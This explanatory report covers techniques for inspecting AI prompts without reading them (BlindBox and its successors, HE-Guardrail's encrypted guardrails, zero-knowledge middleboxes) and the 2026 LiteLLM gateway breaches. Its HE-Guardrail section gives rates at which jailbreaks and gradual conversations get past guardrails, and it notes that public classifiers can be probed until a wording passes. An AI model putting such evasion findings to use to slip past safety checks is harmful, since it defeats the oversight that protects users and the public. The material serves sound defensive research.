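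Encrypting a packet with BlindBox took the sender about 30 times as long as with HTTPS alone. On a typical home connection of 20 megabits per second, the delay was tolerable, and complete web pages took at most about twice as long to load. On a link 50 times faster, the sender's processor could not keep up, and pages took up to 16 times as long.

BlindBox's main problem was setting up connections. An ordinary HTTPS connection took 73 milliseconds to establish, while BlindBox needed 650 milliseconds for a list of 10 keywords, 1.6 seconds for 100 and 9.5 seconds for 1,000. It took 97 seconds for a typical intrusion-detection list of 3,000 rules, which contains roughly 10,000 keywords. Each garbled circuit was 599 kilobytes, which implies about 6 gigabytes for the full list, though Wang and colleagues put the set-up traffic at about 4.3 gigabytes. Sherry and colleagues concluded that BlindBox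 was practical for long-lived connections but not yet for short ones with many rules.

After that, the tokens add to the traffic. Each byte of text produces a five-byte token, while images and video need none. On the 50 most popular websites, tokens increased the data sent by a factor of 4 for the median page and 24 for the worst. Sherry and colleagues reduced those factors to 2.5 and 14 by making tokens only where a keyword could plausibly begin or end, such as at a space or punctuation mark. With fewer tokens, BlindBox still found 99% of the attacks that Snort's string rules detected in recordings of a student hacking contest.

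A prompt is nearly all text, so it would have close to the full fivefold overhead, but it is short. A 2,000-character prompt would need about 10 kilobytes of tokens, less than a small photograph. The set-up is a much bigger obstacle for AI traffic, since few people would wait a minute and a half before asking their first question.

### PrivDPI, Pine and PrivBox

Later designs focused on reducing that delay. *PrivDPI* (Poh, Ning and colleagues, 2019) replaced the garbled circuits with a faster way of encrypting the rules and reused some intermediate results in later connections. For 3,000 rules, it prepared the encrypted list 288 times faster than BlindBox, which would cut 97 seconds to about a third of a second. Over 20 consecutive connections, it was more than 1,000 times faster. However, PrivDPI took six times as long as BlindBox to make tokens. It produced about 17,000 a second, so a 2,000-character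 prompt would take a little over a tenth of a second.

*Pine* (Ning, Huang and colleagues, 2020) moved the remaining set-up off the user's device. It assumes a company whose staff all reach the internet through one gateway. The gateway prepares the rules with the middlebox once, in advance, for everyone behind it, and cannot read the traffic. For a connection with 5,000 tokens and 6,000 rules, Pine took 665 milliseconds, 27% less than PrivDPI's 912, and exchanged 92.3% less data. A company could also add rules without making each device repeat the set-up. With 3,000 new rules, a connection took 425 milliseconds, compared with 914 for PrivDPI.

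Pine also hides the rules from the middlebox, which matters when the middlebox runs in another company's cloud. It encrypts tokens somewhat faster than PrivDPI does, but its running time and traffic still grow in proportion to the length of the text.

The faster designs protected users less well. Ning and colleagues showed that a PrivDPI middlebox could create valid rules of its own if the possible rules were few enough to guess. P2DPI, proposed in 2021, identified and was meant to correct another weakness in PrivDPI, which let the rule generator alone compromise users' privacy. Wu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *PrivBox*, then found a similar flaw in P2DPI. In each case one party could search the traffic for words that nobody had approved, whereas in BlindBox this would require collusion.

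PrivBox divides the secrets needed to make a rule between the middlebox and the rule generator, so neither can forge one alone. Wu and colleagues say this gives PrivBox the same level of privacy as BlindBox, which none of the faster schemes they compared it with had achieved. An endpoint still needs less than a second to prepare 3,000 rules for its first connection, and later connections reuse that work.

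The drawback is again the time needed to encrypt tokens. PrivBox encrypts about 4,700 a second, so a 2,000-character prompt would take roughly 0.4 seconds and a 100,000-character document about 21. In tests on the same machine, PrivBox was about 1.5 times slower than PrivDPI at encrypting tokens, a smaller gap than between their published rates. It was faster on repetitive text because it can reuse earlier work when a token recurs, and it overtook PrivDPI once about 92% of the tokens had appeared in previous sessions. That could suit AI applications that resend the whole conversation with each new message, though Wu and colleagues did not test any.

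Combining BlindBox's protection with a tolerable set-up time therefore took ten years. All three repairs kept the eight-byte tokens. PrivBox also still requires that nobody control both the middlebox and the rule generator.

### How much tokenising adds to the traffic

In *Practical Encrypted Network Traffic Pattern Matching for Secure Middleboxes*, Lai, Yuan and colleagues criticize the eight-byte tokens, calculating that sliding-window designs multiply traffic by 77 to 120. These figures are far above the fivefold increase from BlindBox's window because Lai and colleagues assume the sender makes a separate set of tokens for every length of string on the list. Snort's list had 82 lengths and a larger one had 130. BlindBox uses a single length and splits longer strings into pieces, so the higher figures do not apply to it.

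They do point to a real limitation, however. BlindBox uses a fixed window of eight bytes, so it cannot search for anything shorter, and a rule for "HIV" would need an additional set of shorter tokens. Bkakria, Cuppens and Cuppens similarly object to the fixed length in *Privacy-Preserving Pattern Matching on Encrypted Data*. They also argue that BlindBox misses a keyword split across two fragments of the text. This seems to be a misreading, because BlindBox starts a new token at every byte.

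Lai and colleagues propose encrypting the text one byte at a time instead, so that a rule of any length can match. Their design multiplies the traffic by five regardless of what the list contains, the same increase as with BlindBox's basic window. This flexibility requires more memory, about 800 megabytes for the encrypted form of the larger list. The design also needs a gateway at the company that handles the plaintext, so it would hide the text from an outside inspection service but not from the employer.

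### Who would have to install it

An employer can introduce TLS interception on its own, but BlindBox also requires the receiver to run special software that helps prepare the rules and checks the tokens. When prompts go directly to an AI company, that company is the receiver and would have to take part. If the employer also wanted to inspect the model's answers, the AI company would be the sender and would have to make tokens from every answer.

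Poh, Divakaran and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Privacy-Preserving Techniques for Encrypted Traffic Inspection over Network Middleboxes*, doubt that website owners would agree to this. Their conversations with companies suggested that asking every endpoint to install such a system was not feasible. A site like Google or Amazon would have to support many employers' systems, with little reason to trust those employers or pay for the work. Businesses still preferred interception, with exemptions for sensitive sites such as banks. The survey carries some weight because Poh and Ning had worked on PrivDPI.

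A hospital could avoid the problem by running BlindBox between its laptops and its own AI assistant, since it controls both. This would hide the plaintext from the proxy, but the assistant's server and every later party would still handle it.

Sherry and colleagues tested BlindBox with web pages, synthetic traffic and intrusion rules, while Pine and PrivBox were tested with sets of tokens and rules. All three systems were research prototypes, and their designers reported no deployment on AI traffic. The commercial proxies and guardrails from Cloudflare, Google and Check Point check customers' prompts in plaintext.

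### Fixed strings and the meaning of a prompt

Some of what employers want to keep out of prompts consists of fixed strings, such as passwords, confidentiality markings on files, and code names of unannounced products. Private encryption keys are usually stored in files that begin with a standard line containing the words "PRIVATE KEY". BlindBox could find all of these while leaving the rest of the prompt unreadable.

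The list of strings then becomes a risk itself. In BlindBox both the rule generator and the middlebox know the rules, so a hospital that wanted to search for its passwords or its patients' names would have to give both of them that list. Pine hides the list from the middlebox but not from the rule generator. The hospital could write its own rules, but if it also ran the middlebox, it would control both parties that BlindBox is supposed to keep separate. Long lists also slow down set-up. If set-up time grew in proportion to the length of the list, BlindBox would take more than a quarter of an hour to set up each connection with 100,000 patient names.

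Card numbers and social security numbers are harder to detect because the employer knows their format but not their values. Finding them requires regular expressions, which BlindBox can apply only after a match on a forbidden string has allowed it to decrypt the text.

Most of what makes a prompt sensitive or dangerous has no fixed wording. A rule for "Helen Marsh" would miss "the principal of Eastbrook Elementary", just as the rule for "hepatitis" missed the nurse's "hep C". The hepatitis rule could just as easily produce a false positive when a student asks whether the hepatitis B vaccine is safe in pregnancy, a question that mentions no patient.

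String rules suit intrusion detection better than AI monitoring. An attack on a flaw in conventional software often has to include particular bytes to work, so security companies can list those bytes. A language model responds to meaning, so someone who wants dangerous instructions, or wants to hide a prompt injection in a document, can word the request in countless ways or in another language, and the model may well comply with any version.

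The unlocking mode could in theory combine the two approaches, with a string match releasing the text to a classifier that evaluates its meaning. This would work only if the keywords appeared in nearly every harmful prompt and in few harmless ones. A broad keyword such as "diagnosis" would unlock much of a hospital's traffic, while a narrow one would let most harmful prompts through without reaching the classifier.

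Judging the meaning of a prompt while it stays encrypted requires a different technique, homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. Sherry and colleagues rejected it in 2015 because it was at least 100 million times slower than computing on plaintext.

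## HE-Guardrail and safety checks on prompts the server cannot read

Homomorphic encryption has become much faster since Sherry and colleagues ruled it out in 2015, and researchers can now run a modern language model on a prompt that stays encrypted. The company running the model sees neither the question nor the answer. It also cannot tell whether someone is asking for something dangerous, because ordinary guardrails need plaintext. HE-Guardrail, which South Korean researchers published in September 2026, tries to solve this by running the guardrail on the encrypted prompt too.

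### Adding and multiplying hidden numbers

A toy version of homomorphic encryption needs only a secret number, say 1,001. Adding a multiple of the secret to a small number hides it. The number 5 might become 3,008 (5 plus three times 1,001), and 8 might become 7,015 (8 plus seven times 1,001). Someone who doesn't know the secret can still add the two hidden numbers and get 10,023. Whoever holds the secret divides that by 1,001 and finds a remainder of 13, the sum of 5 and 8. Multiplication also works. The product of 3,008 and 7,015 is 21,101,120, which leaves a remainder of 40, the product of 5 and 8, when divided by 1,001.

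An attacker could easily break this version. Real schemes mix small random errors into the numbers to protect the secret, so the server can multiply an encrypted number only so many times before having to refresh it, a slow step called bootstrapping.

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (unlike BlindBox's eight-byte tokens), and represents each token as a list of numbers. It mostly multiplies and adds these numbers, but it also needs divisions, square roots and exponentials, which CKKS, the usual encryption scheme for this purpose, cannot compute directly. Programmers approximate these operations with polynomials, which use only addition and multiplication. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) needed 5,890 bootstrapping steps to process a single 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B, a fairly small model from Meta.

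The user's computer encrypts the prompt and keeps the secret key. The server holds the model in readable form, runs it on the encrypted prompt and sends back an encrypted answer that only the user can decrypt. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists what the server still learns, including the length of the prompt and the running time. If the hospital employee's laptop encrypted prompts this way, the AI company could draft the letter about Helen Marsh without learning her name or diagnosis.

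The hospital's own proxy and gateway could not read the prompt either. Like any scanner between the laptop and the model, they would find only encrypted numbers, even after decrypting the TLS connection. The encryption would also hide a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier work on encrypted models focused on servers that might try to read users' data and mostly ignored malicious users. In those designs, the server has to return whatever the model produces.

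### How a hidden verdict selects the answer

HE-Guardrail keeps the verdict encrypted and uses it in a calculation:

1. The user's computer encrypts the prompt and sends it to the server.
2. The server runs the model on the encrypted prompt. In parallel it runs a guardrail, which produces an encrypted score.
3. The server compares the score with a threshold. CKKS has no comparison operation, so a polynomial does this approximately. The result is an encrypted number *g*, close to 1 if the prompt seems safe and close to 0 if it seems harmful.
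4. The server combines the model's answer, *Y*, with a prepared refusal, *R*, such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request."
5. The user's computer decrypts the result and displays whichever text came through.

The combination in step 4 is

$$Z = g\,Y + (1-g)\,R + (1-g)\,\xi$$

*Z* is the answer if *g* is 1, and the refusal plus some random noise, *ξ*, if *g* is 0. The server performs the same steps in both cases and cannot tell which text it has sent.

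The noise hides the suppressed answer, which would otherwise be visible because *g* is never exactly 0. Min and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary of four tokens, in which the model's answer is the first token and the refusal is the fourth. Without noise, if *g* is 0.01, the user decrypts the list (0.01, 0, 0, 0.99). The software would display the fourth token, but a curious user could see from the 0.01 that the suppressed answer was the first. With noise, the list might be (0.13, −0.08, 0.15, 0.94). The fourth value is still the largest, but the first no longer stands out.

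Min and colleagues adapted three existing guardrails. Llama Guard 3-8B is a separate language model that classifies the prompt as safe or unsafe. JBShield checks whether the numbers inside the main model, after it has read the prompt, resemble the patterns that harmful prompts and jailbreaks produce. GradSafe calculates how the main model's settings would have to change to make it comply with the prompt, because unsafe prompts tend to require similar changes.

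An outside inspection service could in principle run Llama Guard, which needs only the prompt. JBShield and GradSafe need access to the main model's internals, so the AI company would normally have to run them itself. None of the three reads the model's answer. Min and colleagues left out guardrails that read it, because these can start only once the answer is complete and would add to an already long wait.

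### What the tests found

The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the instruction-following version of Llama-3-8B. Min and colleagues tried 2,215 attacks from six families and 1,805 harmless prompts. The attacks included handwritten jailbreaks, software-optimised prompts, disguised or translated requests, and conversations that gradually approach a harmful subject. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful.

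The encrypted guardrails made the same decision as their plaintext versions in 99.7% of cases, so encryption barely reduced their accuracy. The guardrails themselves performed less well. The attack figures below are averages that weight each family equally.

| Guardrail | Attacks the guardrail let through | Attacks that produced a harmful answer | Harmless prompts refused | Extra GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
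| None | – | 11.0% | – | – |
| Llama Guard | 38.7% | 7.1% | 1.83% | about 140 GiB |
| JBShield | 77.0% | 11.0% | 0.06% | about 5 GiB |
| GradSafe | 62.3% | 10.8% | 0.17% | about 110 GiB |

Without any guardrail, only 11% of attacks succeeded, mainly because the model often refuses harmful requests on its own. JBShield blocked nearly a quarter of the attacks but did not lower the success rate, so the ones it caught would have failed anyway. Llama Guard cut successful attacks by about a third. It also refused more harmless prompts than any other guardrail tested, though it had only 33 false positives out of 1,805.

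All three let through at least 98.5% of the gradual conversations. Plaintext guardrails have the same weakness, but with plaintext a company can have someone read a suspicious conversation later.

Min and colleagues report that the guardrails added no delay because they ran on a second GPU (the type of processor that runs most AI models) and finished before the main model had produced its 200-token answer. The server can also pack Llama Guard and the main model into the same encrypted data, which avoids the extra memory but halves the number of requests it can handle at once, from sixteen to eight. Min and colleagues do not report how long a complete answer took.

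### Encrypted and unencrypted running times

Other groups have timed Llama-3-8B on encrypted prompts of 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in November, contains some of the latest figures. The table compares results on Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU. The unencrypted time comes from Jayashankar's group.

| Source | One H100 | Eight H100s |
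|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted model | 0.03 seconds | – |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | 370 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Fan and colleagues | 366 seconds | – |
| You and colleagues | 94.5 seconds | 25.3 seconds |

On a single H100, the fastest encrypted version therefore took roughly 3,000 times as long as the ordinary model. Sherry and colleagues cited a far larger slowdown, but for network inspection rather than language models. You's group cut the time to 21.6 seconds with eight GPUs of another type, and a competing system reportedly takes 20 seconds.

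These times cover only processing the prompt, until the model can produce its first token. Every further token of the answer needs more encrypted computation, and few chatbot users would wait for a full answer. HE-Guardrail also handles inputs of 2,048 tokens, sixteen times as long as the prompts in these tests.

A guardrail could be much smaller than Llama-3-8B. BERT-Base, an older model that developers often use to classify text, has about 110 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, compared with Llama's 8 billion. You et al. ran it on an encrypted text in 15 seconds on one H100 and just under 5 seconds on eight, compared with 0.007 seconds for the unencrypted version. A few seconds would be tolerable for checking an email before it leaves the hospital, but probably not for every message in a chat.

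Jayashankar and colleagues think homomorphic encryption is best suited to work that can wait, such as searching a law firm's documents or running a disease-prediction model on patient records. Trusted execution environments, which rely on hardware instead of mathematics, are much faster.

### Blocking a request without being able to report it

HE-Guardrail can block a dangerous request by keeping the answer from the user, but it cannot report the request to anyone else, because the verdict stays encrypted under the user's key. The user sees the refusal, but the AI company does not know that one occurred.

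The company therefore can't count a user's failed attempts, suspend an account or report a threat to the police. A user who gets a refusal can keep rewording the request until they run out of time or money. Min and colleagues acknowledge that human moderators can't serve as the usual fallback. The company would also struggle to improve its guardrail, since it would hear about a false positive only if the user complained.

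This is enough for some purposes. A hospital that wants to stop patient names from leaving in prompts may not need to know who typed them, particularly if most leaks are accidents. It is poorly suited to an AI company that wants to find people planning an attack, because such people are likely to persist after a refusal.

The company could ask the user's computer to decrypt the verdict and send it back, but a dishonest user would report that everything was safe. A design that reliably revealed the verdict would also recreate the danger that hidden rules pose in BlindBox, since a company could choose a guardrail that detects mentions of a trade union and learn who had written about one. Because HE-Guardrail hides the verdict, the company could use such a guardrail to deny those users answers but not to identify them.

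Users would still have to trust the company to run the guardrail it had announced. HE-Guardrail assumes that the server follows the agreed procedure, and Jayashankar and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption does not by itself prove that a server ran the right computation. A user whose prompt was refused could not tell whether the guardrail had blocked it as dangerous or as politically unwelcome.

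Reporting would be possible if the hospital, rather than the individual employee, held the encryption key. The hospital would encrypt prompts and send them to an outside inspection service, which would run its classifier without being able to read them. The hospital would then decrypt the verdicts and follow up on the worrying ones. The inspection company could no longer read Helen Marsh's diagnosis, but employees would gain no privacy from their employer, which would hold both the text and the verdicts. The hospital could run these checks overnight, when a delay of a minute per prompt would matter less.

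### Proving that a message obeys a rule

Another approach is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) credit blockchain developers with much of the technique's recent development. Grubbs, Arun and colleagues applied it to network inspection in *Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes* (2022). In their design, the user's computer checks its own traffic against the network's rules, then sends the middlebox a proof that the encrypted message complies.

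Grubbs and colleagues' main example is a school network that has to block adult websites. Before visiting a site, a browser sends a DNS query, which asks for the network address of a name such as oak.example. Schools commonly filter these queries, but browsers increasingly encrypt them and send them to outside companies. The researchers wanted the school to be able to enforce a blocklist of two million names without seeing which sites its pupils visit.

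The computer downloads the blocklist when it joins the network. For each query, it proves that it has decrypted the encrypted message with the right key, that it has found the requested name in the text, and that the name is not on the list. Because the list is in alphabetical order, the computer only has to prove that the name falls between two neighbouring entries, instead of comparing it with all two million. For example, if maple.example and pine.example are neighbours, oak.example cannot be on the list. The proof does not reveal which two entries were used.

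The decryption step was the hardest to design. TLS 1.3 allows encryption methods under which someone can construct a message that decrypts to different texts under different keys. A dishonest user could use such a message to prove that a harmless text was acceptable while the server read a forbidden one. Grubbs and colleagues prevent this by tying the proof to the handshake that opened the connection, since the handshake determines which key the server will use.

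Only the middlebox and the user's computer need new software. The website or DNS company does not have to install any, which avoids a serious obstacle that BlindBox faced. Most of the extra computation and storage falls on the user's computer. On an eight-core cloud machine, preparing the proof that opens a connection took about 14 seconds, and preparing the proof for each later query took about 3 seconds. The middlebox could check a proof in 5 milliseconds or less. Users also had to store hundreds of megabytes of data.

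Two years later, in *Zombie*, Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues reduced the delay to about a quarter of a second per query, partly by doing some work while the computer was idle. They also offer a mode in which the middlebox forwards a message immediately and checks the proof afterwards. The user then notices no delay, but a forbidden message leaves the network before anyone detects it.

The administrator learns very little about violations through the middlebox. An honest computer does not send messages that break the rules, so the administrator never hears about them. If a message arrives without a valid proof, the administrator knows which computer sent it and can disconnect that computer, but has no text to investigate. Grubbs and colleagues did not try to stop every determined user, because they thought that would turn filtering into censorship.

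### Why rules about meaning are harder to prove

Zhang and colleagues also wrote proofs for five of Microsoft's rules for detecting sensitive data, which cover American bank account, driver's licence, taxpayer, social security and passport numbers. The text stays hidden, unlike in BlindBox's unlocking mode. However, a proof for a 2,000-byte message, about the length of a long prompt, took 6.4 seconds and used 10 gigabytes of memory on a 16-core server. A proof for a 100-byte message took 0.2 seconds.

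Proofs take a lot of computation because programmers have to rewrite the rule as a circuit, a fixed set of additions and multiplications. An ordinary program can stop searching once it finds a match, or skip instructions that don't apply, but a circuit has to include every step the program might need for the longest message it might receive. Even comparing two numbers takes many operations. The alphabetical shortcut kept the check of a name against the two-million-entry blocklist to about 40,000 multiplications.

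No such shortcut exists for deciding whether a prompt asks for help with a weapon. The proof would have to cover a classifier's entire calculation, and a model like Llama Guard performs billions of multiplications for each token. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured one proof system, zkLLM, on a 7-billion-parameter model. Proving a single run took 388 seconds, and checking the proof took 2.36 seconds.

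Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) reports proving times of 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter and token. That is at least 40 times faster than zkLLM, though partly because of better hardware. At that rate, a proof for a classifier with 8 billion parameters and a 500-token prompt would take two to three seconds. *Sable* does not yet hide the data it proves things about, but FlashProve, another system in its comparison, does so at a similar speed.

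Those speeds require a powerful GPU, and FlashProve ran on an H100. The computer that makes the proof must also have the plaintext. A hospital laptop would be far slower, and sending the prompt to a rented GPU would give another company the text that the proof is meant to hide. A smaller classifier might run on the laptop, but it would probably be less accurate.

The user's computer would also need a copy of the classifier, because Zhang and colleagues' system works only with public rules. Making the rule public does little harm when it is a list of adult websites. But if the rule is a classifier, anyone could privately test different wordings until one passed, then send it with a valid proof.

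## LiteLLM and the security failures of an AI gateway in 2026

AI gateways process prompts in plaintext, and LiteLLM is one of the most popular gateways. It is open-source software that lets applications call more than 100 AI providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in a single format. Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, cites data from Wiz, a cloud security company, that LiteLLM is present in about a third of cloud environments. Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* puts its downloads at around 97 million a month, though automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

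Many organisations run LiteLLM on their own servers, so its developer, also called LiteLLM, does not handle their prompts, but they still depend on its code. In 2026 attackers twice got malware into official LiteLLM releases, and the US government listed at least three flaws in the software as being exploited.

### Why the prompts and the keys end up together

An AI provider recognises a paying customer by an API key, a long password that a program sends with each request. Without a gateway, every application needs a copy of each key it uses, and a large company can end up with copies in dozens of places. With LiteLLM, the providers' keys stay in the gateway. Each application gets a substitute key that works only there, and an administrator can limit that key to certain models, give it a budget or cancel it without affecting the other applications.

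The gateway is also a convenient place to remove passwords or patients' names from a prompt before an AI company receives it, and to record who sent what. LiteLLM gives the example of a finance agent that several business units share, where the gateway keeps each caller's permissions, spending and audit records separate. This is useful, particularly for a hospital that has to account for its use of patient records.

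Anyone who takes over the gateway gets the keys to every AI account it uses and can read the text as it passes through. Many gateways also connect models to outside tools, such as a company's databases, so an intruder may be able to use those too.

Inspection can also expose keys to people who shouldn't have them. In a report dated 18 March 2026, LiteLLM disclosed that some custom guardrails had made the gateway write API keys into its logs in readable form. Administrators with access to the spending logs could see the keys, as could anyone with access to a monitoring system that received the same data. LiteLLM fixed the fault but did not know how long it had lasted. It did not report that anyone had misused the keys.

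### The malicious releases of March

Six days later, on 24 March, attackers uploaded two versions of LiteLLM containing malware to PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner the company used to check its own code. A hacking group called TeamPCP had already compromised Trivy and used it to steal passwords, keys and access tokens, apparently including credentials for LiteLLM's PyPI account.

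The malware searched each computer for cloud credentials, database passwords, server login keys, and similar secrets. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. According to SOCRadar, a threat intelligence company, the malware could run whenever Python started, even if no program was using LiteLLM. Several other AI packages install LiteLLM automatically, so some victims may not have known they had it.

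PyPI blocked the two compromised versions after about 40 minutes, but LiteLLM told anyone who had installed the package within a window of more than five hours to check their systems. Customers of its hosted service were not affected. Neither were users of its official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, because the image did not use the compromised packages. The March malware therefore mainly endangered developers' computers and CI/CD pipelines, the automated systems that build and test software, and many working gateways were never exposed to it.

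### How many organisations were affected

Comparitech repeated an early estimate that the attackers had stolen around 500,000 credentials. Better figures appeared in August, when security firms published analyses of files the attackers had collected. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) gives the first two sets of figures below, and Corgea (2026), a software security company, gives the third.

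| Firm | Organisations | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Hudson Rock | 2,488 business domains | 433,909 files, including 118,829 sets of data from build machines |
| CloudSEK | More than 2,500 | About 434,000 pipelines |
| StepSecurity | 2,186 | 78,330 secrets |

The number of organisations is fairly consistent, but the number of pipelines is probably too high. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) reports that CloudSEK built its dataset from roughly 434,000 captured files. Hudson Rock counted nearly the same number but traced only about a quarter of them to build machines.

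CloudSEK warned that the figures "should not be read as proof that every listed organization was successfully compromised", according to CPO Magazine. Some of the credentials could not be linked to any organisation.

LiteLLM was responsible for only part of the exposure. SOCRadar describes the 40 minutes on PyPI as the last stage of a five-day collection that began with Trivy, and StepSecurity's count covers the whole period from 19 to 24 March. The figure of 2,500 is best understood as the number of organisations whose credentials may have leaked during the wider campaign. It is not known how many of those credentials were later used.

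### The Mercor breach

One company, Mercor, confirmed a breach. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*, reports that the company described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on LiteLLM. Mercor said it had moved promptly to contain the incident and that outside experts were investigating.

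Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to contain internal messages and two videos of conversations between Mercor's AI systems and its contractors. Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about these claims, and it was not clear how Lapsus$ had obtained the data.

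If the videos are genuine, they are the closest any of these incidents came to a theft of AI conversations, though they more likely came from a company's file storage than from text passing through a gateway. The breach suggests how a stolen credential can give attackers access to private material that the original malware did not reach.

### Three flaws that attackers were using

CISA keeps a catalogue of software flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. It added flaws in LiteLLM in May, June and September 2026.

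The first flaw let someone without an account read the gateway's database and possibly change it. NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, the US government's public record of the flaw, warns that this could expose the credentials the gateway manages. A researcher had reported the flaw through LiteLLM's bug bounty programme, and LiteLLM released a fix before publishing its warning. SC Media reported that attackers were exploiting the flaw within 36 hours of the warning. CISA listed it on 8 May and set an 11 May deadline for dealing with it. An intruder would have found prompts in the database only if the organisation had chosen to store them there.

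The flaw listed in June let attackers run their own commands on the gateway's server, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*.

The third flaw let people without a valid key use the tools connected to a gateway. If one of those tools searched a company database, an intruder could search it too. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, described the flaw in July, after LiteLLM had fixed it in version 1.84.0. Shriki, whose team at Wiz had found the flaw, confirmed that hundreds of gateways on the public internet were vulnerable. CISA's 2 September additions to its list of exploited flaws included LiteLLM, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).

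Wiz had also set up decoy servers to see what attackers would do. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the intruders stole credentials and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency.

### A way in through the guardrail

Wiz also scanned 3,074 publicly reachable LiteLLM installations. It found that 9.6% (about 295) accepted the default master key or required no key, so anyone who connected to one had administrator access.

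They also found a flaw in a LiteLLM feature that lets administrators write their own guardrails as small programs that run on the gateway's server. The flaw allowed an administrator to run any code on the server and take complete control of the machine. On a properly locked gateway, only someone who already had administrator access could do this. On those 295 or so installations, anyone on the internet could have taken over the server and possibly gone on to the rest of the organisation's cloud account.

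The 9.6% figure covers only gateways open to the internet. Many organisations keep theirs on a private network, where Wiz's scan could not have found them, and some of the public ones may have been experiments with nothing valuable inside. Wiz also sells protection against this kind of problem. Even so, the scan found hundreds of cases of an elementary mistake, leaving a default key in place.

LiteLLM has released patches for the flaws Wiz reported. It did not patch a related weakness because it does not consider it a vulnerability. That weakness could let someone with valid access obtain the server's cloud credentials.

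### The warnings of October

On 13 October the guardrail vendor Check Point published two more flaws. *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) quotes a Check Point researcher who concluded that anyone with an account on a vulnerable gateway could take it over. The second flaw could expose the keys to the organisation's AI accounts.

LiteLLM had fixed both by version 1.83.9, released months earlier, so the warning was mainly for organisations that had not updated. Check Point advised them to delete accounts they no longer needed and to test whether limited roles actually restricted what users could do. Christopher Jess, a manager at the security company Black Duck, called the findings "familiar application security failures". They had little to do with AI, except that an intruder can steal more from an AI gateway.

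At the time, LiteLLM had not yet disclosed a more urgent problem, a critical flaw that affected only customers with an enterprise licence. An outsider who could reach one of these customers' gateways could become its administrator. According to *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* (Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026), the company completed a fix on 6 October. It gave the fix privately to those customers and did not announce the flaw until 27 October.

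LiteLLM kept the fix private because anyone can now ask an AI model to compare a new release with the previous one and work out what flaw it repairs. The company now assumes that attacks will follow the release of a fix, rather than a published warning as they used to. The secrecy lasted a week longer than planned because making sure that each customer had heard about the fix and installed it was harder than distributing it.

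### The compromised release of 21 October

While that secret fix was still going out, attackers took over LiteLLM's release system and published another malicious version, 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to May, when the company accidentally published a file containing an administrator's key online. Staff noticed, deleted the file about three hours later and made a note to cancel the key, but nobody cancelled it, and it still worked when an attacker used it on 10 October.

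The key gave access to an internal system for running AI coding agents. That system held an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, where LiteLLM stores its code. The token carried far more permissions than the agents needed. The attacker used it to steal two engineers' tokens and credentials for several other systems, then searched those systems mainly for keys to AI providers.

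LiteLLM normally required someone to approve each release from a particular device in its office. It had relaxed this rule that week so that engineers could issue fixes more often, and any two of them could now start and approve a release. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and the other's to approve it. The secret fix may have added to the pressure, since Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer say that engineers had to build and test every release twice while it lasted. But the stricter rule would probably not have prevented the attack, because the owner's token had enough access to remove the rule.

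The malicious version appeared at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM noticed it shortly before 13:00 and had it removed from PyPI by 13:23. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20, partly because the company had to wake the people who could remove them.

Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) lists cloud credentials, developers' secrets and AI provider keys among the malware's targets. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, adds that the malware took the provider keys from the gateway's database and installed a backdoor.

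The October attack was more dangerous to working gateways than the March attack because the official Docker images also contained the malware. For almost three hours, an organisation that pulled the latest image would have received the malware. Customers using LiteLLM's private enterprise release were unaffected.

### What attackers took and what they could have read

LiteLLM and the firms that examined the two malicious releases describe the theft of credentials, but do not report that attackers took prompts or answers from a gateway. Credentials are easier to profit from because a thief can sell a provider's key or use it to run AI models at the victim's expense, but would have to sort through prompts to find anything valuable.

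Attackers may still have read prompts unnoticed, since copying text on a gateway doesn't necessarily interrupt the service or leave an obvious trace. Stolen cloud credentials could also give them access to the storage where an organisation keeps its gateway's logs. If the hospital in the earlier example had used LiteLLM with the default key on a public address, a stranger could have read Helen Marsh's diagnosis. The lack of reported cases is mildly reassuring, but most investigators were looking for stolen keys rather than copied prompts.

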